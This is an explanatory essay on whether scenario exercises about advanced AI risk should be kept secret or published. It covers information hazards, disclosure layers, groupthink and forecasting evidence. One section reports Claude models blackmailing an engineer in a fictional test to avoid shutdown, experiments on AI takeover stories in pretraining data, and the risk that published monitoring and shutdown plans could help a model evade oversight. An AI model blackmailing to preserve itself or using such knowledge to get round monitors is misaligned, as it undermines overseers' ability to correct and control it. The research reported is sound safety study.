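# Secrecy and scrutiny in scenario exercises about advanced AI risk

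## What an exercise can keep secret

A scenario exercise is a structured session in which people work through an imagined future, usually a bad one, to find out how they and their institutions would cope. Armies have used such exercises since the 1820s, when Prussian officers took up a map game called *Kriegsspiel*. Emergency planners use them to rehearse disasters and epidemics. More recently, governments, think tanks and AI companies have begun to rehearse crises involving advanced AI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has held an AI exercise, and the research organisation RAND has run a series.

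Much of this goes on in private. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been gaming out a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event. They expect the event would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises" but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The article includes a few of the planners' assumptions, for instance that Democrats would move fast to shut AI down after winning the midterm elections, but nothing about how anyone tested them.

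People who favour privacy worry that publishing an exercise could give attackers ideas, make participants guarded and reveal too much to rivals. People who favour publication worry about closed exercises, whose scenarios, methods and findings are available only to their participants and sponsors. Outsiders can't scrutinise these exercises, so mistakes may survive. Both worries are reasonable, and they often concern different parts of the same exercise.

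### Tabletop exercises, wargames and written scenarios

A tabletop exercise is a discussion, usually a few hours long, in which participants respond to an unfolding crisis in assigned roles. A facilitator describes an event, the group discusses what it would do, and the facilitator continues the story. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers et al., 2026) describes a common teaching format in which instructors give every team the same prompts and each team works out its own response under time pressure. In that format, the story can continue regardless of what a team decides.

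A wargame has opposing sides whose decisions change what happens next. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* lists three essentials: players who make decisions, friction that makes those decisions hard, and consequences that the players must face. A live opponent is the familiar source of friction, but scarce resources or conflicting information can also provide it, and a wargame doesn't need to involve combat. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which the players are governments and technology companies racing to build radically transformative AI.

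Adjudication means deciding what follows from the players' moves. An expert can rule on the outcome, the players can agree on it, a computer model can calculate it, or rules fixed in advance can determine it.

People use the terms "tabletop exercise" and "wargame" loosely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call Intelligence Rising a tabletop exercise, although its players compete. In *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies for Congress, treats tabletop exercises as a type of wargame. The name of an event is therefore a poor guide to its design, and it is better to ask whether the players could have changed the story.

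A written scenario has no players, so its author decides everything that happens. Once the scenario is published, readers can read the whole story, though the research and discarded drafts can stay private.

### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose a finance ministry wants to know how it would handle an AI-driven attack on the payment system. As the sponsor, the ministry sets the question and pays a research institute to design and run the exercise.

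The designers write a scenario in which card payments fail at three banks on a Monday morning, and by noon investigators suspect that criminals are using a commercial AI model to find and exploit flaws in the banks' software. The designers invite twenty people from the ministry, the central bank, the police and an AI company, and ask four security specialists to play the attackers. They also write a briefing pack, which states that the company can cut off access to its model within an hour.

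The exercise runs for three rounds. In the first, the ministry's team asks the company to cut off the model. The company's team hesitates because hospitals use it too, but eventually does so. The adjudicator, a retired official, rules that the attack slows down. The attackers try something else in the second round, and by the third the ministry's team is mostly arguing about what to tell the press. Evaluators take notes throughout. Under the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the doctrine the US government offers emergency planners, the facilitator of a tabletop exercise should remind players that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment", and the evaluators should observe without attributing remarks to individuals.

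Right after the exercise, the players discuss what went well and badly. The evaluators then compare what people did with what the plans required, look for causes, and draft an after-action report, which records what happened and what the organisers learned. In the American system, the report comes with an improvement plan, and FEMA, the US federal emergency agency, expects the two documents to cover strengths, weaknesses and corrective actions. Senior leaders of the participating organisations review the draft and confirm the findings, so they are judging findings about their own organisations. A meeting then agrees on the fixes and gives each one a deadline and an owner, and someone tracks them until they are done. The final report goes to planners, participants and other "stakeholders, as appropriate", so the organisers can decide whether to release it more widely.

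The ministry's main finding is that it has enough time, provided it phones the AI company in the first hour. This depends on one line in the briefing pack, which makes it possible for the company to cut the criminals off. Nobody could do that if they were running a downloaded copy of a model with freely available weights. An engineer who read the pack might notice this in a minute, but one who saw only the finding would have no reason to doubt it.

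### The layers of disclosure

An exercise has several disclosure layers, which are parts that its organisers can publish or withhold separately, so the ministry can publish some and keep others secret.

| Layer | Who might want it | Whom its release might harm |
|---|---|---|
| That the exercise took place | Legislators and voters who wonder whether anyone is preparing | The sponsor, if people mistake a rehearsal for a forecast |
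| Who took part and who paid | Readers who want to know whose expertise and interests shaped the result | Participants, who may face the press or an unhappy employer |
| The scenario | Organisations that want to run it themselves; specialists who could test its assumptions | The public, if it describes a workable attack; any company or state cast as the culprit |
| The rules and adjudication | Researchers checking whether a finding came from the players or from the designers | The sponsor, if the rules contain real response times or capabilities; a consultancy that sells the method |
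| The players' decisions | Analysts who study how officials behave under pressure | Players whose mistakes become public; a government whose rivals learn what it would concede |
| The findings | Anyone who would have to act in a real crisis | Organisations with weaknesses on the list, and their customers until someone repairs them |
| The follow-up | Auditors and legislators checking that the repairs happened | Officials who left them undone; the public, if the record points to a gap that is still open |

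In practice, organisers disclose some of these and withhold others. OpenAI's statement to Curi disclosed the top layer and very little else. The US Marine Corps told GAO that it planned to publish unclassified versions of its main wargame reports within 90 days of each event, which would release some of the findings but keep the classified detail secret. Gruetzemacher and colleagues identified recurring strategies across 43 games, and this kind of reporting can show how players tend to behave without exposing any one of them.

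The separation is never perfect, though. If the ministry publishes both its guest list and a record of each team's moves, readers can probably work out who panicked. A recommendation to buy a backup for a particular payment switch also gives attackers a fairly good hint about where to attack.

The case for privacy is perhaps clearest for players' decisions. Some players refuse to make any decisions because they fear being judged for a wrong one, and NATO Allied Command Transformation warns that this makes effective wargaming impossible. Excluding outsiders only partly solves the problem, since the player's boss may be in the room.

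The balance looks different for the rules and adjudication. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) says the reasons for each outcome should be clear and open to scrutiny, mainly so that participants can understand what happened to them. It also warns that an adjudicator can become a "dominant player" whose own beliefs drive the result. The retired official did roughly that in the payment exercise by accepting the one-hour cut-off. Publishing the ruling would embarrass the official slightly, and it is hard to see what an attacker would gain from it. That won't hold for every exercise, because military rules may contain the true range of a missile.

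### Common confidentiality rules

Organisers who want to limit what leaves the room usually reach for an existing rule.

- Classification has the force of law: a government marks information by the damage its release could do and restricts it to people with clearance. US defence wargames are usually classified, according to GAO, and so they typically take place in secure facilities.
- Under the Chatham House Rule, which takes its name from a policy institute in London, people may use what they hear at a meeting but may not reveal who said it or who else took part. Chatham House also allows for events "off the record" where the Rule is not strict enough.
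- FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a standard from an association of cybersecurity response teams, has four labels for how far information may travel: red (the individual recipients only), amber (their organisation and its clients, where they need to know), green (the wider professional community, but no public channels) and clear (anyone).

The Chatham House Rule protects participants' identities but leaves people free to pass on the scenario and the findings, although it doesn't oblige anyone to write them down. A Traffic Light Protocol label can go on any document, but FIRST states that the protocol is not a formal classification scheme and is not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws. A private company can keep an exercise secret without any of these arrangements by not publishing it.

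### Quality and influence

Whether secrecy does any damage depends on what an exercise is for. An exercise can be judged on its quality, meaning that its assumptions were sound and its findings hold up, and on its influence, meaning that someone with power learned of a finding and acted on it.

A good exercise can easily have no influence. A US defence wargame ends with a report to the sponsor, which is free to use or ignore the results. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, organisers seldom released findings during the Cold War, for political reasons or because of classification. A poor exercise that has influence is more dangerous than a good one that has none. If the finance ministry rewrites its crisis plan around the one-hour cut-off, its exercise will have been very influential and will have left the country worse prepared.

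Secrecy can make an exercise better or worse. It can exclude an engineer who would have caught a mistake, but it can also allow the exercise to use better information. US defence officials told GAO that when wargame designers lacked the relevant classified data, the games became less realistic and participants drew flawed conclusions. Something similar probably applies to AI, where companies know things about their unreleased models that outsiders don't. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, whose own game does not belong to a company, accept that people with only public information are likely to have a limited or flawed understanding.

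An exercise's influence is hard to establish even when its record is open. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month British wargame of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 vessels were in operation by the tenth day and the crossing took 34 days, by which time Germany had won. One of the game's architects made sure the results came up in Parliament, and the UK Ministry of Defence credits the game with new mobilisation plans and joint planning with Belgium. That is an unusually clear path from finding to action, but the ministry also credits the game with the Entente Cordiale between Britain and France, which the two countries had signed in April 1904, the year before the game. Sponsors and enthusiasts like to claim influence, and their claims need checking as much as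 the findings do. US defence officials were more cautious, telling GAO that it is difficult to trace a specific policy to any one wargame.

Whether the imagined events came true is a poor test of an exercise's quality. Admiral Chester Nimitz seemed to support that test in 1950, when he told the US Naval War College that its games had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. But he was speaking to the people who ran the games, five years after winning the war. He also said that players had fought that war in a great many different ways, and with enough versions, most of what happens will have appeared in at least one.

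One run of an exercise can show that an event is plausible but not that it is probable, because players choose differently each time and chance plays a part. Suppose the payment exercise had also revealed that the ministry had no night-time phone number for the AI company. That finding would be true whether or not an attack ever came. If the ministry then got the number and a real attack did little damage, the exercise might even seem to have been unnecessary. A real attack could also begin on a Monday morning, exactly as in the scenario, and the exercise's advice about the first hour could still prove useless.

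Since events are such a poor test, a critic has to examine the assumptions and the reasoning that led from them to the findings, and ideally rerun the exercise with other people to see whether the findings recur. To do this, the critic needs the scenario and the rules, not just a summary of the findings.

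## The information-hazard case for keeping scenarios private

The scenario and rules that a critic needs could also help someone carry out the attack. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the usual term for this kind of worry, "information hazard", and in *Information Hazards* (2011) he defined it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or helps someone cause it. He thought people overlooked such hazards because they are often subtler than physical threats.

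Designers invent the events in a scenario, but to make them believable they usually include true facts about how banks, power grids or AI models work, and most of the hazard comes from those facts.

### How a published exercise could do harm

Bostrom's typology classifies the ways information can be dangerous, and *Types of information hazards*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the definitions. The simplest type is a data hazard, in which specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, is dangerous. In the finance ministry's payment exercise, a designer who wanted realism might attach details of a real, unrepaired flaw in the banks' software, along with the instructions that got an AI model to find it. Publishing those details would be dangerous and do little to help critics, who can judge the ministry's plan without them.

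An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without details. For example, the specialists playing the attackers might realise that criminals with an AI model could do more damage by making customers distrust their bank balances than by stopping payments. An editor can't remove the dangerous part of that insight and publish the rest.

An attention hazard is the risk of causing harm by drawing attention to facts that are already public. For example, all three banks might rent their AI fraud detection from the same supplier, which anyone could learn from their annual reports. Few criminals read those reports, but if the government builds an exercise around that supplier's failure, criminals who hear about it learn that experts consider the failure important enough to occupy twenty people for a day.

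Exercises can also expose their sponsor's plans and gaps, which matters most when the reader is a rival government. For example, officials in an exercise might have to decide whether to cut the power to a data centre because an AI system there has escaped its developers' control, and might take two days because nobody in the room knows who has the legal authority. A rival that read the findings would learn how long the confusion would last, and perhaps what the government would concede in the meantime.

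Finally, an exercise can alarm a rival even if it reveals no weakness. Suppose a government rehearses its response to a foreign company about to build a far more capable AI than anyone else's, and in one run the players choose to sabotage the company's data centres. The designers see this as one possible outcome among many, but a foreign analyst who also sees many serving generals on the guest list might mistake it for a plan. Soviet fears about NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise are the usual precedent. Ordinary citizens misread exercises too, as the conspiracy theories about pandemic exercises show.

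These hazards belong to different disclosure layers. The attack details are in the scenario's technical annex, the two days of confusion are in the players' decisions and the findings, and much of the alarm comes from the list of participants. So a good reason to withhold one layer often doesn't justify withholding the others. The idea hazard is the exception, since a single idea can appear in the scenario, the decisions and the findings.

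### What attackers already know

Terrorists have learned from open publications in at least one clear case. According to *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from RAND's Meselson Center, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, started an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical books and journals. The group copied methods from peer-reviewed articles, assembled a rudimentary laboratory and began growing the bacteria, but the planned attack never happened.

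Al-Qaeda took laboratory methods from the journals, and crisis scenarios don't normally contain any. RAND's researchers limit their concern to information that someone could use to cause broad-scale harm with little or no modification. The scenario "Criminals use an AI model to find flaws in banking software" falls far short of that standard. A scenario about an AI-designed pathogen might come closer, particularly if the exercise's designers asked biologists to make it convincing.

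The usual reply to the hazard argument is that capable adversaries already know. This is probably right for the most capable, since a state's cyber unit doesn't need a finance ministry's scenario to think of attacking payment systems. The reply is much less convincing for a small criminal gang, and AI may be weakening it further. An idea used to be fairly safe to publish if only a few experts could carry it out. If a model can supply much of the expertise, more of the people who read the idea can act on it, and the old distinction between a dangerous idea and dangerous data begins to weaken.

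Defenders also need to know about any weakness an exercise finds. The payment exercise includes only three banks, but many others probably run the same software and would share its weaknesses. Keeping a finding secret protects them only from criminals who don't already know about it. The organisers can often solve this problem by telling the affected banks privately before publishing. Once the banks have repaired the flaw, the hazard is mostly gone, so the information-hazard argument supports delaying publication much better than it supports permanent secrecy.

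Keeping a scenario private works less well when it exposes a gap that nobody can repair quickly. If a government has no legal power to shut down a data centre, it may need a year to get a law passed, and it can hardly persuade a legislature to pass one without mentioning the gap.

It isn't clear whether secrecy makes a rival more or less alarmed. NATO had not published Able Archer, for example, and the exercise still reportedly alarmed the Soviet Union. A rival that learns of a closed exercise through its spies must guess its purpose, and may guess wrong. Publishing at least the purpose and the fact that the events are imaginary would give the rival's analysts some reason to be less alarmed, though they might not believe it.

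### The unilateralist's curse

The argument so far assumes that one organisation decides whether to publish. In practice, several may arrive at similar scenarios, as the AI companies that have been gaming out a public revolt seem to have done. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered several agents who all want the common good and can each take a step that affects the others. They showed that if each agent acts on its own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best.

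Suppose ten groups hold the same scenario, which really is too dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. A single mistake is enough to release the scenario to everyone. The chance that all ten groups judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one publishes it. With twenty equally careful groups, that chance rises to about 64%.

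The same thing happens if the groups estimate how good or bad publication would be and their estimates vary around the truth. The most optimistic of the ten groups decides whether publication happens. If the errors follow a bell curve, that group will on average overestimate the benefits by about one and a half standard deviations, even though the typical group is unbiased. A group about to publish something that nine others have kept private should therefore wonder whether it has noticed something they missed or has made the largest error.

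The 40% figure holds only if the groups judge independently. If all ten asked the same consultant, they would be right or wrong together, and the risk would stay at 5%. For real groups, the risk is presumably somewhere between 5% and 40%.

An obvious remedy is to have the groups decide together. If six of the ten had to agree before anyone published, the chance of a wrongful release would fall to about three in a million. But the groups can't vote unless they know about one another and have compared what they hold, so a completely closed exercise rules out the best protection against the curse. Giving every group a veto creates a different problem. If each group has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking a harmless and useful scenario dangerous, there is a 40% chance that at least one blocks it. One argument for accepting this is that a group can publish later but can never take a publication back.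 That argument seems right for a recipe but is harder to defend for an adjudicator's ruling or a list of assumptions.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, disputes that conformity is an improvement and points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support their principle. The payment exercise suggests one possible reason. If nine groups believe that an AI company can always cut criminals off within an hour, and the tenth has an engineer who knows about downloadable models, the nine win a majority vote. Voting protects against errors that one group makes alone, but it makes things worse when most groups have missed the same thing.

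### Whether officials speak freely only in private

Another reason for privacy, unrelated to attackers, is that people may speak more candidly. A central banker who would admit in a closed room that the bank has no idea whom to call may talk in public about its robust procedures. If everyone at an exercise talks like that, the participants will learn nothing from it and have little worth publishing.

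Most of the support for this comes from people who run exercises, as with NATO's warning about players who fear being judged. These organisers have watched many officials, so their view deserves some weight, but it is an impression, and someone who has run only closed exercises has nothing to compare them with. A proper test would give the same scenario to two similar groups of officials, tell one that the findings would stay private and the other that a summary without names would be published, and count the gaps each group admitted. Without such a comparison, it's reasonable to believe that privacy helps, but not to estimate how much.

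Even at its strongest, the argument is mainly a reason to withhold who said what. Players who fear for their careers need anonymity, but organisers can protect it and still publish the scenario, the rules and a summary of the findings. Publishing the payment exercise's faulty briefing pack wouldn't expose anything a player said, because a designer wrote it before the players arrived.

Anonymity has limits, though, especially in a small group. If only one AI company took part, "a representative of an AI company" practically identifies the speaker. The company's lawyers may also worry more that someone admitted the safeguards were weak than about who did, since a court or a regulator could use the admission against the company even without the speaker's name.

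Publication could also make the written report less candid, even if the players spoke frankly during the exercise. The senior leaders who review an American after-action report already have some reason to soften findings about their own organisation, and they would have more if they expected journalists to read it. This is a reason to have someone other than those leaders write the public version, or at least to keep the evaluators' original notes.

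### AI takeover stories as training data

Publishing a scenario about AI could affect how later AI models behave, a hazard that scenarios about floods or wars don't carry. Companies first train large language models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, a stage called pretraining, and then train them further to be helpful assistants, which is called post-training. If a published story about an AI that deceives its makers and seizes power ends up in the pretraining text, a later model might learn from it that this is how AIs behave.

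Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" describes an AI that acts against what its developers intend. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the problem, calls it "pretty hypothetical" but thinks the mechanism is likely real. A takeover story is fiction, so it isn't an information hazard under Bostrom's definition, but an author would have the same reason to keep such a scenario private.

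Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary web text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AIs misbehaving in one case, and facing the same temptations but behaving well in the other.

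The team then gave the models 4,174 short dilemmas, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 had written the dilemmas from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. One dilemma, about an AI that must decide whose goals to build into its successor, came from the published scenario AI 2027. The invented documents covered the dilemmas from the articles but not those from the textbook, so the textbook dilemmas tested whether any effect carried over to new situations. The figures show how often each model chose the misaligned answer.

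| Training text | Dilemmas from articles | Dilemmas from the textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Existing writing about AI as a whole seems to have made the ordinary model worse. But adding billions of words about bad AIs made it only slightly worse still, and no worse on the textbook dilemmas. The good examples had a huge effect, including on those dilemmas.

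Post-training narrowed some of these differences. When Tice and colleagues also instructed the finished models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned answer 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. Oddly, the model trained with added bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later, although they also found that bad examples could have a lasting effect when they came late in training. They trained only one model of each kind, and picking one of two answers is very different from acting in the world.

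In March 2026, OpenAI researchers tested the same documents on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three versions: one trained on 230,000 of the good documents, one on as many of the bad, and one on neither. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training. On dilemmas like those in the earlier study, the versions ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than before. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents mostly led to similar behaviour, and both versions did at least as well as the one trained on neither. On tasks the model carried out alone, the three averages didn't differ significantly. The researchers say they may have used too few documents or added them too late.

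Better-written stories may have a larger effect. Anthropic had found that, in a fictional test, its Claude models would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspected that when safety training hadn't covered a situation, the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, much of it probably from science fiction. Consistent with this, the model misbehaved more often in a similar test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

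Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act, and on stories in which an AI behaves admirably and the narrator explains why. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of them to the documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, and the best mixture of the two cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later training. The researchers aren't sure what makes the stories work, and think that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough. They added only stories about well-behaved AIs, so their experiment can't show how much harm stories about badly behaved AIs had done.

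### One scenario in a very large corpus

All of these experiments changed thousands or millions of documents at once, while a think tank deciding whether to publish a scenario would add a single document. A long scenario of 30,000 words comes to roughly 40,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of bad examples written to match the test, the equivalent of nearly 140,000 such scenarios. This changed the answers by six percentage points on one set of dilemmas and not at all on the other. Even if other websites copied a scenario a thousand times, the copies would total less than 1% of the tokens that Tice and colleagues added.

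This is only a rough guide, because effects may not grow in proportion to the amount of text, and a famous scenario attracts commentary as well as copies. But it supports the position of the AI Futures Project, which has had to answer the charge that its scenario, AI 2027, could bring about what it describes. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group calls anything it writes "a drop in the ocean" and expects post-training to matter far more than pretraining. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion. OpenAI's results fit that conclusion fairly well, but the lasting benefit of good examples in Tice's models suggests that pretraining matters more than the group assumed. The group also concedes that an eerily accurate scenario might be different, since an AI might recognise itself in the story.

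The closest thing to a real case appears in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's safety testing. Anthropic disclosed that an early version of the model sometimes behaved as though it had to protect Jones Foods, a chicken company that its researchers had invented for an experiment on deceptive AI. About 150,000 transcripts from the experiment had got into the training text without the instructions that explained the fictional setting. Published fiction can therefore affect a model's behaviour. But this case involved a very large number of near-identical documents in a distinctive format, and after some small follow-up experiments Anthropic thought it very unlikely that they had affected the model more broadly.

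Anthropic also could no longer rely on tests related to that experiment. Anyone who wants to run the same crisis scenario on several generations of AI models, or on officials who might read it beforehand, faces this problem. It is a decent reason to keep a scenario private until its last use.

If the players in an AI exercise work out how they would notice a model deceiving them, and in what order they would shut it down, those plans are probably more hazardous than a takeover plot, because a misaligned model could use them. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in Transformer for keeping discussions of security measures out of training text, so that an AI would have to work out how to get round them itself and might make a mistake that people could catch. Tice and colleagues have a similar worry about detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's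 reasoning.

AI companies can deal with some of this by filtering training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a small AI model to score documents for dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed the worst and trained a new model on the rest. The new model scored 30.8% on multiple-choice questions about such weapons, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on unfiltered data. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the model's advantage over chance by about a third, with no significant loss on ordinary tests. They suggest using the same method to filter out papers on how AIs could deceive or sabotage. But a model trained without those papers may be less useful to people trying to prevent such behavior.

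Authors can help by adding a canary string to a scenario. This machine-readable marker lets developers find the document and leave it out of training. Anthropic now adds canary strings to the transcripts it releases. They don't interfere with human reading, but they work only if developers look for them and people who copy the text keep the marker. Filtering training text also doesn't affect what a finished model finds when it searches the web, so neither canary strings nor filters would make it safe to publish the technical annex to the payment exercise.

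## Experiments on secrecy and judgement

Hiding a scenario from attackers also hides it from people who could correct it. In the finance ministry's payment exercise, more than twenty intelligent people read the mistaken line about the one-hour cut-off, but nobody corrected it during three rounds of play, the discussion afterwards or a review by senior leaders.

### How a closed group keeps a mistake

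Perhaps everyone made the same assumption. If the designers, the ministry and the company have only dealt with models that run on a company's own servers, nobody will think of a downloaded one. Discussion doesn't help, because people can't argue about something that nobody mentions. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry called a similar problem in Britain's pandemic planning "groupthink".

Even if one player knows about downloadable models, the others may never hear of them. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose between candidates for a student office. They divided the facts in favour of the best candidate among the members, so that no one had enough to tell who it was. The groups mostly talked about facts that everyone already had, and usually chose someone else. Psychologists call this set-up a hidden profile. The students had no secrets and no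 boss to please, so an exercise with an open guest list could go wrong in the same way. But if its organisers published the briefing pack, a reader who knew the missing fact could still point it out.

Pressure from above can also damage a game. Downes-Martin (2014), in *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, describes how a game director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor all try to change a game's design, sometimes during play. He is a research professor at the US Naval War College with more than thirty years' experience of wargames. In one major game, he watched a senior leader and the sponsor's representative overrule the director and change the design halfway through. As a result, the analysts couldn't compare play before and after the change, and the sponsor lost information it needed. In another game, a retired three-star officer who was leading a team redesigned the game while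 playing it.

Some sponsors also arrive with an answer they want to promote. Suppose the finance ministry had just signed an agreement with the AI company that promised a one-hour cut-off. A designer who hoped for another contract might prefer not to test the cut-off, even if nobody mentioned it.

In nearly all the cases of scientific fraud that David Goodstein knew of, the culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expected to reproduce an experiment precisely. Downes-Martin warns that all three may be true of the people around any important wargame. Secrecy clearly makes reproduction harder, but Downes-Martin offers a few anecdotes and no count, so his article can't show how often games go wrong.

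He advises a director whose superiors insist on a change to record in the game report who asked for it and how it probably affected the results. In a closed exercise, that report goes to the sponsor, who may be the person who asked. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that secrecy encourages advisers to speak candidly to those in power. That is plausible for advisers worried about press coverage, but secrecy does little for a designer who is afraid of the sponsor.

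The designers also tend to judge their own work. Usually nobody is assigned to check the briefing pack for accuracy. If the people who wrote the pack also write the report, they would have to disclose any mistakes in it themselves.

### Why more insiders may not help

A worried sponsor might simply ask more of its own staff to review the exercise. Whether this works depends on why people miss things.

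Suppose each reviewer has an independent 20% chance of spotting a particular flaw. The chance that five reviewers all miss it is 0.8^5, or 33%, so they find it 67% of the time. Twenty reviewers find it 99% of the time. Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that everyone inside the organisation shares a blind spot that hides the flaw. This halves both figures, to 34% and 49%, and adding more insiders can never raise the chance above 50%.

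Outsiders who don't share the blind spot change this quickly, even if each is no cleverer than an insider.

| Reviewers | Chance of finding the flaw if everyone is independent | Chance if insiders may share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 5 insiders | 67% | 34% |
| 20 insiders | 99% | 49% |
| 5 insiders and 1 outsider | 74% | 47% |
| 5 insiders and 2 outsiders | 79% | 58% |
| 5 insiders and 5 outsiders | 89% | 78% |

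Outsiders know less because they haven't seen the confidential material, but they don't need to be very good to help. Five outsiders with only a 5% chance each would raise the original 34% to 49%, as much as fifteen extra insiders would.

The model also shows how misleading a clean review can be. Suppose the ministry puts the chance that the exercise contains a serious flaw at 50%, and twenty reviewers find nothing. The chance of a flaw would fall to about 1% if the reviewers were independent, but only to about one in three if they might share a blind spot.

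These numbers are illustrative, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. If the chance of a shared blind spot were 10%, twenty insiders would find the flaw 89% of the time, compared with 75% for a team of five insiders and two outsiders. Outsiders can also have blind spots. Using outsiders doesn't require publication, since a sponsor could show the scenario to a few of them in confidence, but it might pick people who think the way it does.

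### Why people trust secret documents

Officials' wariness might limit the effect of a closed exercise's mistakes, but there is some evidence that secrecy makes people less wary. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments in which people judged information to be better when they believed it was, or had been, secret.

A press account, *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), describes two of them in detail. In the first, 97 Americans recruited online played State Department advisers and considered whether the United States should support each of four foreign politicians, after reading one good fact and one bad fact about each. The researchers told some participants that the bad facts were classified and the good ones public, and told the others the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support was 2.53 when the bad facts were secret and 3.01 when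 the good facts were. The gap, 12% of the scale's range, is probably larger than the effect of a single label, because the researchers moved the label from one fact to the other.

In the second experiment, 56 students at the University of Colorado read two real policy papers from the 1990s about a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru. The papers took opposite sides, according to the researchers' account quoted in Schneier's *Secret Information Is More Trusted*. Each student saw a "declassified" stamp on only one of them. Students rated the National Security Council's paper 8 out of 11 with the stamp and 6.89 without it. Richey's *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (2013) reports a smaller gap from the research, 7.46 against 6.93 on an eleven-point scale. In the third experiment, people also thought better of others' decisions when those decisions rested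 on secret information.

The samples are small, and the participants were students and online volunteers, not ministers. Someone who reads classified documents every day may have learned that most of them are dull, and so be less swayed by secrecy. It is also reasonable to expect secret information to be better, and Travers and colleagues accept that it sometimes is. But a secret label on an exercise report doesn't mean that anyone checked the briefing pack. If ministers react as the volunteers did, secrecy would give a closed exercise some influence that its quality doesn't justify, and the finding about the one-hour cut-off would gain as much influence as a sound one.

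### Analysts with secrets and amateurs without them

A US government programme came closer to testing whether people with secret information judge better. In 2010 the intelligence agencies set up a prediction market on their classified network. Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a $1 contract that sells for 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. The analysts traded in points. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made roughly 190,000 forecasts before the funding ran out in 2020.

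From 2010 to 2015, the agencies' research arm, IARPA, also paid teams of academics to find better ways of combining forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. Most of its forecasters were members of the public who gave probabilities directly, a method called a prediction poll. The project trained them, put some of them in teams, and gave extra weight to the most accurate, whom it called superforecasters.

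Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and his colleagues compared the project with the classified market on 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. Their paper is unpublished, but Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report its main result, that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market. Both work for Good Judgment, the company that continues the project's work. Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better. The classified market scored 0.23 and the public forecasters 0.15.

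### What the 30% figure measured

This result is better known as the rounder claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. That claim seems to come from David Ignatius's *Washington Post* column of 1 November 2013, which said the top forecasters did about 30% better than the average analyst who could read intercepts. Fewer than a fifth of Goldstein's 139 questions had closed by then, so Ignatius must have had another source, perhaps results from an earlier year. Later writers cited Goldstein for the claim anyway. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a version with "25 or 30 percent".

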